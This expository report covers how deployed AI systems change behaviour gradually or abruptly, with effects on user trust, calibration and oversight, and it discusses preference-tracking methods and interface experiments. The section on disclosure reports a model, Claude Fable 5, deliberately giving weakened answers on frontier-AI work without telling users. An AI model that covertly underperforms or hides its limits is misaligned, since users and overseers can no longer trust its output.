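# Gradual and abrupt behaviour change in deployed AI systems, and its effects on user trust and oversight

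## Kinds of behaviour change and what trust means

AI systems keep changing after people have started to use them, either in small steps or all at once. Suppose a user keeps interrupting an assistant's long replies, deleting their closing paragraphs and asking for the gist, and the software infers that she prefers brief answers. It can shorten its replies a little each day, going from 400 words to 100 over a month, or it can switch to 100-word replies the next morning. If it shortens them gradually, she gets longer answers than she wants for weeks and may never notice that anything is different. The overnight switch immediately gives her what she seems to want, and makes it easy for her to see right away if the inference was wrong.

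A behaviour change is a lasting difference in how a system responds to the same kind of request. A gradual change reaches an individual user in several small steps, and an abrupt change in one large step.

### Where changes come from

The shorter answers are an example of adaptation, in which software infers a user's preferences from their behaviour and adjusts to them. A provider can also infer preferences from all its users together. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that picks which of several models will answer. OpenAI continuously trains this router on signals such as users switching models by hand, according to its *GPT-5 system card*. A person's assistant can therefore change because of other users' behaviour, even if her own stays the same.

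Providers also update several parts of their systems directly, including the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5, the older model, improved on the same task. Part of GPT-4's drop came from a weaker response to prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, so the drop does not measure lost arithmetic ability alone.

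Other updates don't change the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system instructions of Claude Code, its programming tool. These instructions are text that the model receives with every request, and the new line limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no loss, but a broader evaluation after release showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line after four days. The limit was meant to make answers shorter, which the user in the opening case seems to want, but it also made the code worse.

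The routing of messages between models can also change. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the service had begun testing a rule that may send single messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a different model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Each switch is temporary, but the rule is still a behaviour change because a message that one model used to answer may now go to another.

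Lastly, the serving software, which runs the model on the provider's machines, can change the model's behaviour. InfoQ (2025) reported on three overlapping faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025. In its worst hour, one of them affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and users' reports did not point to a single cause.

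The remaining source is drift during use, a change that accumulates through small steps, whether or not anyone intended it. A bug in Claude Code in March 2026 is an example. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once to save computing costs. Anthropic found that it instead kept clearing the reasoning at every turn, so the model continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug came from a single software update, but a user in a long session experienced it as a slow decline, so the sources of change can overlap.

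Many writers use "drift" more loosely. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies it to any change in a model's stable tendencies. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies that build on AI models, applies it to quiet changes in provider-hosted models, including those that result from a single update.

### Step size, speed and disclosure

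Discussions of "gradual" change tend to conflate three properties. Step size is the difference between a system's behaviour before and after one step. Speed is how soon the next step follows. Disclosure is whether anyone tells the user. An assistant that shortens its replies by ten words a day takes a month to get from 400 words to 100. One that shortens them by ten words with each reply takes steps of the same size, but a busy user will reach 100 words the same afternoon. Either assistant could notify the user or not.

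A silent change, one that nobody tells users about, can be large. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, though the model name was the same. Two tests cannot show whether the reversal happened in one step or several.

A change can seem larger to people who use a system for daily work than it did in the provider's tests, and they may not welcome it even when it is announced. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model behind Claude Code reasons before answering, from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits, and a dialog in the product explained the reasons for the change. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default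 after about a month.

Disclosure also comes in degrees. Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against its use in developing frontier AI systems. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests for help with this work without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but a researcher who received a weak answer could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it. After a day of protest, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible, and the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) records that flagged requests now fall back to an older model instead. According to the same document, Fable 5 and the restricted model Mythos 5 share the same weights but have different safeguards, so knowing which weights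 are running is not enough to predict how a system will behave.

Whether a change appears gradual or abrupt also depends on whether one looks at a single user or the whole population. In a staged rollout, a provider releases a change to a growing share of users, so the change is gradual across the population but abrupt for each person, who gets the old version one day and the new one the next. GPT-5 was released this way in August 2025, and in an update quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the rollout was taking longer than planned. The three Claude Code changes of spring 2026 each began on a definite date, but they affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, so in the aggregate they looked like a broad, uneven decline.

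### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether a change does harm depends a good deal on what people expected. The standard account of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of automation. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". By this definition, trust is relevant only when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

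Reliance is what the user does with the output, whether they accept it, check it or ignore it. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust, which they treat as an attitude, because other factors also affect what people do. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence is another factor, and people who are sure of their own skill tend to choose manual control when their trust in the machine is low. The other definition of trust that AI researchers cite most often, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention. *Trust Us* reconciles the two definitions by proposing that people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and that trust as an intention is the result. The user with the brief answers might act on the assistant's summary of a news article but reread the original if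 it is a contract, even though their attitude to the assistant is the same in both cases.

Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's actual reliability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after its automated navigation failed. The ship strayed off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of what the system can do, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

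A changing system makes calibration harder, because trust that was accurate last month may not be accurate now. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. A user with low temporal specificity keeps treating an updated assistant as if it were the old one. Functional specificity is how closely trust follows differences in capability between parts of a system. A person may trust an assistant's summaries but not its arithmetic, and an update can improve one and worsen the other.

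People also base trust on different kinds of information. Lee and See distinguish a system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. This distinction helps explain the reaction to Fable 5. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so hardly anyone can have experienced worse performance. The critics Goldman quotes objected to the company's intentions and to the concealment. A change with a tiny average effect can still reduce trust in a provider if it alters what people believe the system is for.

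Studies often don't measure these distinctions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, such as by counting how often users follow an AI system's predictions. Many other studies ask people for one overall trust rating, but *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that calibration relates trust to capability and shifts as people learn. If a rating stays the same after an update, users may have correctly judged that the system was no better or worse, or they may have missed a decline.

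### Predictable errors

A mental model is a user's expectations about what a system will do and where it fails. It is rarely complete, and in Lee and See's account, trust guides how much people rely on a system when fully understanding it is impractical. An incomplete mental model can still be useful if it includes the system's faults. Someone who has learned that an assistant summarises faithfully but always miscounts words will accept the summary and check the count, so the errors do little harm.

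Experiments on automation support this. In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large fault with a constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Most of the research used simplified simulations of real systems, where a constant error is probably easier to learn than the failures of a language model.

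In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure part of the difference for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. They run each task several times and record its success rate *p*. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks.

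Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on ten tasks. One solves the same eight tasks every time and fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other solves each task in four runs out of five, so its consistency is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. A user of the first agent can learn which two tasks to do by hand, but a user of the second has to check everything.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, general assistance and customer service. Accuracy rose over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, but the result means that a provider can replace a model with a more accurate one that users find harder to predict, especially if the new version makes negative flips (errors on cases the old version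 got right).

### Whose interests are at stake

The user who gets over-long answers would probably benefit from a quick switch, because she loses time each day it is delayed. A quick switch could do more harm to someone who has built a routine around the assistant's habits, including its faults.

A business customer, a company that builds a product on a provider's model, has a different problem. *AI Assurance* gives the invented example of a travel assistant that follows an instruction to recommend non-stop flights first for months, then sometimes fails to follow it after an unannounced model update. No error message appears, and the company takes weeks to find the pattern behind its falling satisfaction scores. Such a company would prefer rare changes, even large ones, that are announced in advance so it can test them before they reach its own customers. Version pinning, which lets a customer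 stay on a named, unchanged version, meets this need for a time.

Providers have reasons to change their systems quickly, such as fixing faults and limiting computing costs. Here their interests can differ from those of their users. The Decoder reported that when GPT-5's router was introduced, some users suspected OpenAI of sending costly requests to cheaper models. They could not check because the router was opaque.

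An overseer is a person or team, inside or outside the provider, responsible for checking a system's conduct over time. As Kaplan notes, a model that passes its safety tests on release day may not be the same model a month later. One large change on a known date makes an overseer's job easier because it leaves two distinct versions to compare. A change of ten words a day does not, so the pace that disrupts users least may be the hardest to supervise. If the behaviour is dangerous, the overseer will want it gone immediately, even if that disrupts users' habits. Even abrupt changes can be hard for a provider to detect. When Anthropic's staff began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, they could not at first distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback.

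## How a system decides that a user's preferences have changed

An assistant that adapts to a user first estimates what she currently prefers, then picks a response that fits the estimate. Even if each piece of evidence changes the estimate only slightly, the user may see the assistant's behaviour change abruptly.

### Evidence of a change

A request for shorter replies is explicit evidence of a user's preferences, and so is a low rating. Deleting the last paragraph of a draft is implicit evidence, because the user may have disliked its length, its tone or a single wrong fact. Implicit evidence is much more common. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of personalised assistants built from over a million social-media interactions, in which only about 5% of the signals were explicit. In nearly two-thirds of the interactions, the user skipped a post, perhaps out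 of dislike or haste.

To deal with this ambiguity, Jiang and colleagues count one point for each explicit action that supports a proposed preference and half a point for each implicit one. A lasting preference needs 20 points from explicit actions or 50 points (100 actions) from implicit ones. A short-term interest needs only 3 points. They tuned these values to their own data, so another system would need different ones.

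Many assistants store their conclusions about a user as memories, short notes that the model can read in later conversations. *AlpsBench* (2026), another test of personalisation, frames each update as a choice between keeping an old note, adding a new one and modifying the old one. For example, the assistant can add a note when a user who likes rock mentions a jazz concert. But if a user who liked detailed answers asks for the gist, the assistant has to decide whether the old note still holds.

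How a system decides that a user's preferences have changed depends partly on how often preferences change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences that a planned new experience might affect, then to rate the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these moves may be ordinary inconsistency in how people fill in surveys.

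### Averages and changepoints

One way to estimate a preference is an exponentially weighted average, which moves a little with each observation. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, apply it to qualities such as the length and formality of replies:

new estimate = β × old estimate + (1 − β) × latest observation

The constant β lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the past more weight. Suppose β is 0.8, the estimate of the length a user wants is 400 words, and every new observation indicates 100. The estimate falls to 340, then 292, then 254, and reaches 132 after ten observations. A single odd request changes the estimate little, but after a real change in preference the user gets replies of the wrong length for some time.

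Changepoint detection asks instead whether the old preference has been replaced. In the method of Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, the software tracks the run length *r*, the number of observations since the last change. With each observation the run either grows by one or resets to zero. If changes come every λ observations on average, the software calculates a weight for each possibility:

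weight of *r* + 1 = P(*r*) × π(*r*) × (1 − 1/λ)

weight of 0 = the sum, over all *r*, of P(*r*) × π(*r*) × 1/λ

Here P(*r*) is the previous probability of that run length, and π(*r*) is the probability of the latest observation given only the observations in that run. Dividing each weight by their total gives the new probabilities. After fifty requests for about 400 words, a request for 100 is very improbable if the long run is still going. A few such requests shift most of the probability to short runs, and the older observations stop affecting the estimate. The estimate then drops quickly towards 100 and is less certain because it rests on little data.

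The better method depends on how the preference changes. *LATTE* (2026) shows that a plain average of a user's whole history can be more accurate than the latest observation of her preference when drift is small compared with noise. Under steady drift, however, the average lags by half the total change. If the length she wants falls from 400 words to 100 at a constant rate, the average is still about 250 when she wants 100. Adams and MacKay's method suits a sudden change better, since it assumes a stable pattern between changepoints.

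Some systems combine a slow estimate with a fast one. *MATE* (2026), a method for recommending content, has a long-term memory that updates cautiously and a short-term memory that reacts quickly and forgets sooner. Sun and colleagues compare an average of the last few turns with the exponentially weighted one, and treat a large gap between them as a sign of change. But they measure length from the assistant's replies, so the measure partly reflects the system's own behaviour rather than the user's preferences.

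### From belief to behaviour

Suppose an assistant asks for confirmation before deleting a file, and its user may now prefer that it go ahead without asking. The prior probability of this new preference is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each instant approval of a deletion is three times as likely under the new preference as under the old one, so by Bayes' rule it triples the odds that her preference has changed.

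The system gains 1 point for switching correctly, loses 3 for switching wrongly, and scores 0 for staying. If *p* is the probability that the user has the new preference, the expected score for switching is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3.

| Observations | Belief in the new preference | Expected payoff of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −2.6 |
| 1 | 25% | −2.0 |
| 2 | 50% | −1.0 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 |
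| 4 | 90% | +0.6 |

Switching is worthwhile only when the estimated probability that the user's preferences have changed exceeds 75%, so the system's behaviour changes abruptly at the fourth observation even though the probability rose steadily. The calculation treats the observations as independent. If the user approved all four deletions quickly because she was late for a meeting, the four approvals provide little more evidence than one would.

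*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives the general rule of comparing the expected value of acting with that of not acting. Under this rule, the system switches once its belief that preferences have changed exceeds L/(L + G), where G is the gain from switching correctly and L is the loss from switching wrongly, both relative to staying. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in other work, which raises the threshold. The timing also depends on the prior. Starting from the 17.5% that Li and colleagues measured after new experiences, belief would reach 85% at the third observation, and the system would switch one step earlier.

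Some behaviours, such as length and tone, can change gradually. An assistant that is unsure whether a user wants 400 words or 100 can write 250. There is no such midpoint between asking before a deletion and not asking, though designers can sometimes create one by making mistakes easier to undo, for example by moving files to a recoverable bin. If that cuts the loss from a wrong switch to 1, the threshold for switching falls to 50%. Software can also turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. Sun and colleagues convert their scores into labels for the model's instructions, so a fall in information density from 0.34 to 0.32 changes the label from "moderate" to "sparse".

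Choosing between modes at random is worse than blending them. When the system puts the probability that preferences have changed at 50%, switching has an expected payoff of −1 and staying has 0, so choosing between them with equal probability gives −0.5. A random mixture never has a higher expected payoff than the better option, and it makes the system harder to predict. If the assistant skips confirmation three times in four, the consistency formula of Rabanser and colleagues, applied to whether the prompt appears, gives 0.25 instead of 1. The user is still interrupted sometimes but cannot rely on the prompt to catch a mistake.

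A fixed threshold can also cause erratic behaviour when the assistant's belief stays close to it. Suppose the assistant has switched at 90%, and the user then restores a deleted file, which is three times as likely under her old preference as under the new one. Belief returns to 75% and the assistant goes back to asking. One more quick approval makes it switch again.

Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode prevent this. If the user loses half a point to relearning with each change, entering the new mode is worthwhile only above 87.5%, and leaving it is worthwhile only below 62.5%. The assistant still switches at 90%, but it now keeps its current mode at 75% and goes back at 50%. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few minutes. However, a wrong switch lasts longer, so for something as risky as deletion the user also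 needs a direct way to turn the mode off.

### Asking before switching

The assistant can also ask whether the user still wants to confirm deletions. If her answer is reliable and the interruption subtracts 0.2 points, asking has an expected payoff of *p* − 0.2. This is better than staying or switching without asking when *p* is between 20% and about 93%, so the assistant would ask after the first observation. If the interruption subtracts 0.6 points, asking is best only when *p* is between 60% and 80%, so the assistant would ask after the third observation. With a penalty of 0.75 or more, asking is never worthwhile. Asking also tells the user about the change in the assistant's behaviour before it happens.

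Timing affects how much a question disrupts the user. Horvitz's program LookOut read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. Studies of its users found that people took longer to be ready for help when a message was long, so the program waited longer before offering it. A system can also show alternatives without asking a question. *ODIN* (2025), a tool that turns plain-language questions into database queries, can offer both readings of "total sales" when a user only weakly prefers one.

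Asking users whether their preferences have changed works only if the system notices a reason to ask. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested agents on household and shopping tasks with simulated users. After the agents had learned a set of preferences, the researchers changed the preferences and gave the agents a second round of practice before a final test without feedback.

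| Agent | Household success after the change | Shopping success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory. Once it had confident notes, it saw no ambiguity and stopped asking, even though the notes were out of date. Corrections worked because users gave them whether or not the agent was in doubt. However, these users were simulated and reliably gave corrections, while real users may put up with a poor response without comment.

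### Lasting changes, passing moods and different tasks

A user's correction can mean that a preference has changed for good or only that it has an exception, and the two kinds of correction can sound almost the same. In an illustration by Liang and colleagues, an agent brings Coke to a user who usually likes it, but she is sleepy and prefers tea at such times. The agent should add that condition to its notes and keep Coke as the default. When she later switches from tea to coffee, the agent has to revise the note itself.

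A system can also mistake a new task for a new preference. In a demonstration by Sun and colleagues, a user asks for short jokes, then says she has a serious task and wants a detailed explanation of quantum computing. The system adapts at once, which is right for that task, but nothing in the conversation suggests that she has stopped liking short jokes. If the system stores the shift as a lasting change, it may give her a long, detailed answer the next time she asks for a joke.

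Language models have difficulty setting aside a valid preference when it doesn't suit the situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference suited only one of them. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

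When the models wrote their own answers, both answers in a pair were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, depending on the model. In 71% to 92% of pairs, the models used the preference in both situations. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities without choosing, though a real user might have found some of them helpful. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found a related problem with preferences about how an assistant should interact. Memory kept in files helped models select the right preference, but they also applied it in the wrong contexts.

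### Tests of preference tracking in language models

HorizonBench tests whether models notice a lasting change in preference that the user never states. Its 360 simulated users each have about six months of conversations. One prefers Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model then chooses among five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the replies usually fits the old preference.

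The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Ten models scored below 20%, partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. On average, 29.2% of the wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so a large part of the difficulty was identifying any preference from a long history.

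In a smaller experiment designed to isolate the problem of updating, Li and colleagues gave newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. People could usually infer the change. When three annotators saw the old preference and the user's messages about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases.

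The models did not behave much like either an average or a changepoint detector, both of which should do better as evidence for the new preference accumulates. In one set of histories, the models' average accuracy was 21.5% when the new preference appeared more often than the old one, and 29.2% when the old one appeared more often. In another set, accuracy was slightly higher when the new preference appeared more often.

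*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of unstated changes, with 400 scenarios and three questions about each. In one, a user cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The questions test whether the model detects that the cycling has stopped, whether it resists a request that assumes the user still cycles, and whether it takes the injury into account when planning a commute. The best system in the main comparison scored 55.2%. Models often accepted outdated assumptions contained in the user's question.

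Memory systems that search for relevant passages can miss a change in preferences, because the conversation about the event behind it, such as a promotion or an injury, may not resemble the later question. In HorizonBench, a keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, fewer than the 22.1% expected from a random selection. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a similar failure with a user who gave up pork. A memory system that summarised her history recorded the change, while one that searched her history kept returning her old pork orders.

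Summaries sometimes help. In PersonaMem-v3's test of expired short-term interests, GPT-5.5 scored about 80% with a summary it wrote and updated itself, and 73% with the full history. With Mem0, a commercial memory product that searches stored facts, it scored 57% and relied on the outdated preference in 51% of cases. But a summary cannot preserve an inference the model never made. When Li and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answer from their own notes on the relevant conversations, their scores fell to 21.5% and 42%.

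## How relearning costs set the size of each change

An assistant that has concluded a user wants shorter replies can cut them from 400 words to 100 in one step or several. After each step, the user has to relearn what to expect. Whether several small steps take less total effort than one large step depends on how fast the relearning effort grows with the size of a step.

### When small steps pay

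Let D be the total change and n the number of equal steps, so that each step has size D/n. Suppose that each step costs the user F + k(D/n)². F is a fixed cost that she pays for any change, however small, because she has to notice it, rule out a fault and adjust. The second part is disruption, and k sets how much of it a step of a given size causes. Because the size is squared, a step twice as large is four times as disruptive. Over all n steps,

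total cost = nF + kD²/n

More steps raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, near n = D√(k/F).

If one unit is 30 words, the change from 400 words to 100 has size D = 10. With k = 1 and F = 4, the best plan is five steps of 60 words, which cost 40 in total, compared with 104 for the overnight switch. If F is 100, a single jump is best, costing 200 compared with 250 for two steps. A company that retests its whole product after every update is in this second case.

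The user also loses out while waiting for the full change. Suppose the assistant takes its first step at once and one more in each later period, and the user loses 1 point per period for every unit still to go. With five steps, gaps of 8, 6, 4 and 2 units remain after the first four, which adds 20 points to the total. In general the delay adds D(n − 1)/2, and with F = 4 the best number of steps falls to three, which take the length to 300 words, then 200, then 100.

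| Number of steps | F = 4 | F = 4, plus delay | F = 100 | F = 4, disruption in proportion to step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 104 | 200 | 14 |
| 2 | 58 | 63 | 250 | 18 |
| 3 | 45.3 | 55.3 | 333.3 | 22 |
| 4 | 41 | 56 | 425 | 26 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 520 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 95 | 1,010 | 50 |

In the last column, each step costs F + k(D/n), without the square. The total disruption is then kD for any number of steps, and each extra step adds another fixed cost, so a single jump always has the lowest total cost. The case for gradual change therefore depends on assuming that one large surprise is worse than several small ones that add up to the same change. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

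The calculation also assumes that the user has adjusted to each step before the next one arrives. If the steps come too quickly, she repeats the fixed part of relearning several times and may still experience something close to a single large change.

Disruption might also have a threshold. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes that users see an update as the loss of a companion when it disrupts several defining traits and they cannot fit the result into their existing picture of the AI. If steps below a threshold cause no such loss, the best plan uses the fewest steps that each stay below it. With a threshold of 4 units and F = 4, this plan takes three steps and costs 12. It is worthwhile if crossing the threshold in a single jump would add more than 8 to that jump's fixed cost.

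There is some evidence that larger changes hurt more. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit posts to study 30 occasions on which providers altered or withdrew AI companions. The immediate rise in expressions of loneliness, stress and grief was larger when a change removed more of what sustained the relationship. This is a correlation, and it does not show that harm grows faster than the size of the change, which the case for small steps requires. The study also provides little evidence about small changes because, unless users lost access altogether, it included a change only if a negative reaction to it was documented.

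### Experiments on menus and toolbars

Researchers who study adaptive interfaces, such as menus that rearrange themselves to suit the user, can measure relearning time in seconds. In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) timed 27 students as they picked items from three kinds of split menu, each with a separate section at the top for four items. In the static version, the top section always held the four items that the task required most often. In the adaptive version, the software kept two places for frequently used items and two for recently used ones, and it could swap an item after any selection. In the adaptable version, the top section started empty and the students filled it themselves.

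The selections came from a log of an office assistant's work in Microsoft Word, with names of cities, drinks and so on in place of the real commands. The students made the same 200 selections twice with each menu. In the second round they took 307 seconds on average with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The adaptive menu was significantly slower than the static one, whichever students used first. But only 4 students liked the static menu best, while 15 preferred the adaptable menu and 8 the adaptive one.

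The 22 students who customised the adaptable menu sensibly were as fast with it as with the static menu (301 and 302 seconds). Four of the other five had used the adaptable menu first, before seeing a good arrangement.

Each change to the adaptive menu was small, replacing one item with another, but there could be many changes, so the fixed costs in the derivation could add up. Six students did complain that the menu was inconsistent. However, the adaptive menu started with the same four ideal items as the static one, which left it little room to improve, so the experiment mostly measured the drawbacks of change.

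In an earlier study, Sears and Shneiderman (1994) found strong benefits from split menus. In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) attribute the difference in results to how often the menus changed. The menus in the 1994 study changed at most once per session, while those of Findlater and McGrenere could change with every selection, which probably made them harder to predict. But the baselines also differed. Sears and Shneiderman compared their split menus with ordinary menus, which are easier to improve on than the ideal split menu that Findlater and McGrenere used.

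Gajos and colleagues also ran experiments on making Word's buttons easier to reach. One design copied a button to an extra toolbar, leaving the original in place. Another moved the button from a pop-up menu to the main toolbar, which pushed other buttons aside. Moving should have saved more clicks, because it applied only to buttons that were hard to reach. Yet when 26 people tried the designs on realistic editing tasks, they rated only the copying design significantly above the ordinary interface. In a simpler test, eight people pressed a series of buttons as fast as they could. They were significantly faster with copying than with the ordinary interface, and only marginally faster with moving, though the two designs did not differ significantly from each other.

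Some participants liked the copying design because it left the familiar toolbars unchanged. This suggests that, instead of dividing a large change into small steps, developers could make it less disruptive by keeping the old behaviour easily available. An assistant could show the 100-word answer first and let users open the 400-word one with a click.

A second experiment tested whether users benefit more from an adaptive system they can predict or from one that is usually right. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) gave 23 people an extra toolbar with eight buttons that changed as they worked. The predictable version held the eight buttons they had used most recently, while the unpredictable version changed at random. The researchers arranged the tasks so that the toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time.

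| Toolbar | Time for the task | Frustration (1 to 7) | "I knew when the extra toolbar would have what I needed" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 seconds | 4.23 | 1.95 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 seconds | 3.50 | 3.24 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 seconds | 2.55 | 2.64 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 seconds | 2.73 | 4.24 |

Greater accuracy made people faster and less frustrated. Predictability made them feel more in control but had no significant effect on speed. People were faster with a random toolbar that was right 70% of the time than with a predictable one that was right 50% of the time, so a system that changes often can be worth having if it is accurate enough.

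In this experiment, a wrong guess wasted little more than a glance, because every button was also in its usual place. Predictability probably matters more when errors do more harm, as when an assistant deletes files without asking.

### Planning a sequence of changes

In the derivation, all steps are equal and the costs are known in advance. Todi and colleagues (2021) drop both assumptions in *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their program plans changes to a menu by simulating how the user would relearn it after each change.

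At the end of a session, the program starts from the current menu and an estimate of what the user knows and wants. Each click on an item strengthens her simulated memory of its position, and the memory fades with time. The program estimates her current interests from how often she clicked each item in the last session.

Next, the program evaluates possible changes, such as moving an item, swapping two groups or adding a dividing line. Making no change is always an option. A menu of 15 items with up to eight dividing lines allows more than 500 changes, far too many to try in every sequence. The program therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples sequences at random and concentrates on those that have worked well so far.

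For each simulated change, the program predicts how long the user would take to find what she wants. It makes a separate prediction for each of three strategies: reading the menu from top to bottom, skipping to the group that seems relevant, and going straight to the place she remembers. If an item is not where she expects it, the program adds a penalty for surprise and assumes that she then reads more slowly. This makes the direction of a change matter as well as its size. Someone reading from the top finds an item sooner if it has moved up, but the penalty applies if it has moved down by the same distance.

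The simulated user then makes more selections and learns the new layout, and the next change in the sequence starts from there. The program adds up the time saved over the whole sequence, makes the most promising first change and plans again after the next session. In a conservative setting, it scores each change by the time saved under the search strategy that benefits least, which protects users whose habits it has predicted wrongly.

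The program can also combine several changes and show the user only the result. This lets it choose between a series of small visible changes and one larger one, depending on which it predicts will save her more time.

In tests with 96 simulated users, the program found a change that reduced predicted selection time in 92.7% of cases. The same models guided the search and scored its results, so the result mainly shows that the search works. In another test, 18 people used 15-item menus that started in random order.

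| Menu | Average time to select an item |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | 2,162 milliseconds |
| No changes | 2,283 milliseconds |
| Changes based on how often people clicked each item | 2,298 milliseconds |

People were about 5% faster with the planned changes than with no changes, a significant difference. Fifteen of the 18 participants noticed that the click-based menu was changing, but only two noticed how it was changing, and some found the reordering confusing. With the planned menu, participants noticed that related items had come together.

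Some of the planner's advantage may come from better layouts rather than better-chosen steps, because it could group related items, which a rule based only on clicks does not aim to do. The random starting order also left far more room for improvement than Findlater and McGrenere's ideal menu did. Each person made only 60 selections with each menu, so they had little time to form the habits that make changes hard to adjust to.

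### When users expect an immediate change

In *Guideline 14*, "Update and adapt cautiously", Microsoft advises designers of AI products to limit disruptive changes and to consider both the scale of a change (its step size) and its rate (its speed). In an accompanying design pattern, Microsoft recommends matching both to what users expect. It warns that users can lose the context they were working in if a system quickly replaces most of its outputs, and that a slow change is disorienting when users expect the system to have learned something, such as a name, because they cannot tell whether it has.

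The warning also applies to changes that, unlike a change of name, have a useful halfway point. In the derivation, disruption depended on how far each step moved from the assistant's previous behaviour. Suppose it depends instead on the gap between what the user expects and what she gets, and that she has just asked for 100-word replies. With D = 10, k = 1 and F = 4, an immediate switch meets her expectations, so the total is just the fixed cost of 4. Changing in five equal steps leaves gaps of 8, 6, 4 and 2 units after the first four steps, and none after the fifth. The squares of these gaps add up to 120, and the fixed costs add 20, for a total of 140.

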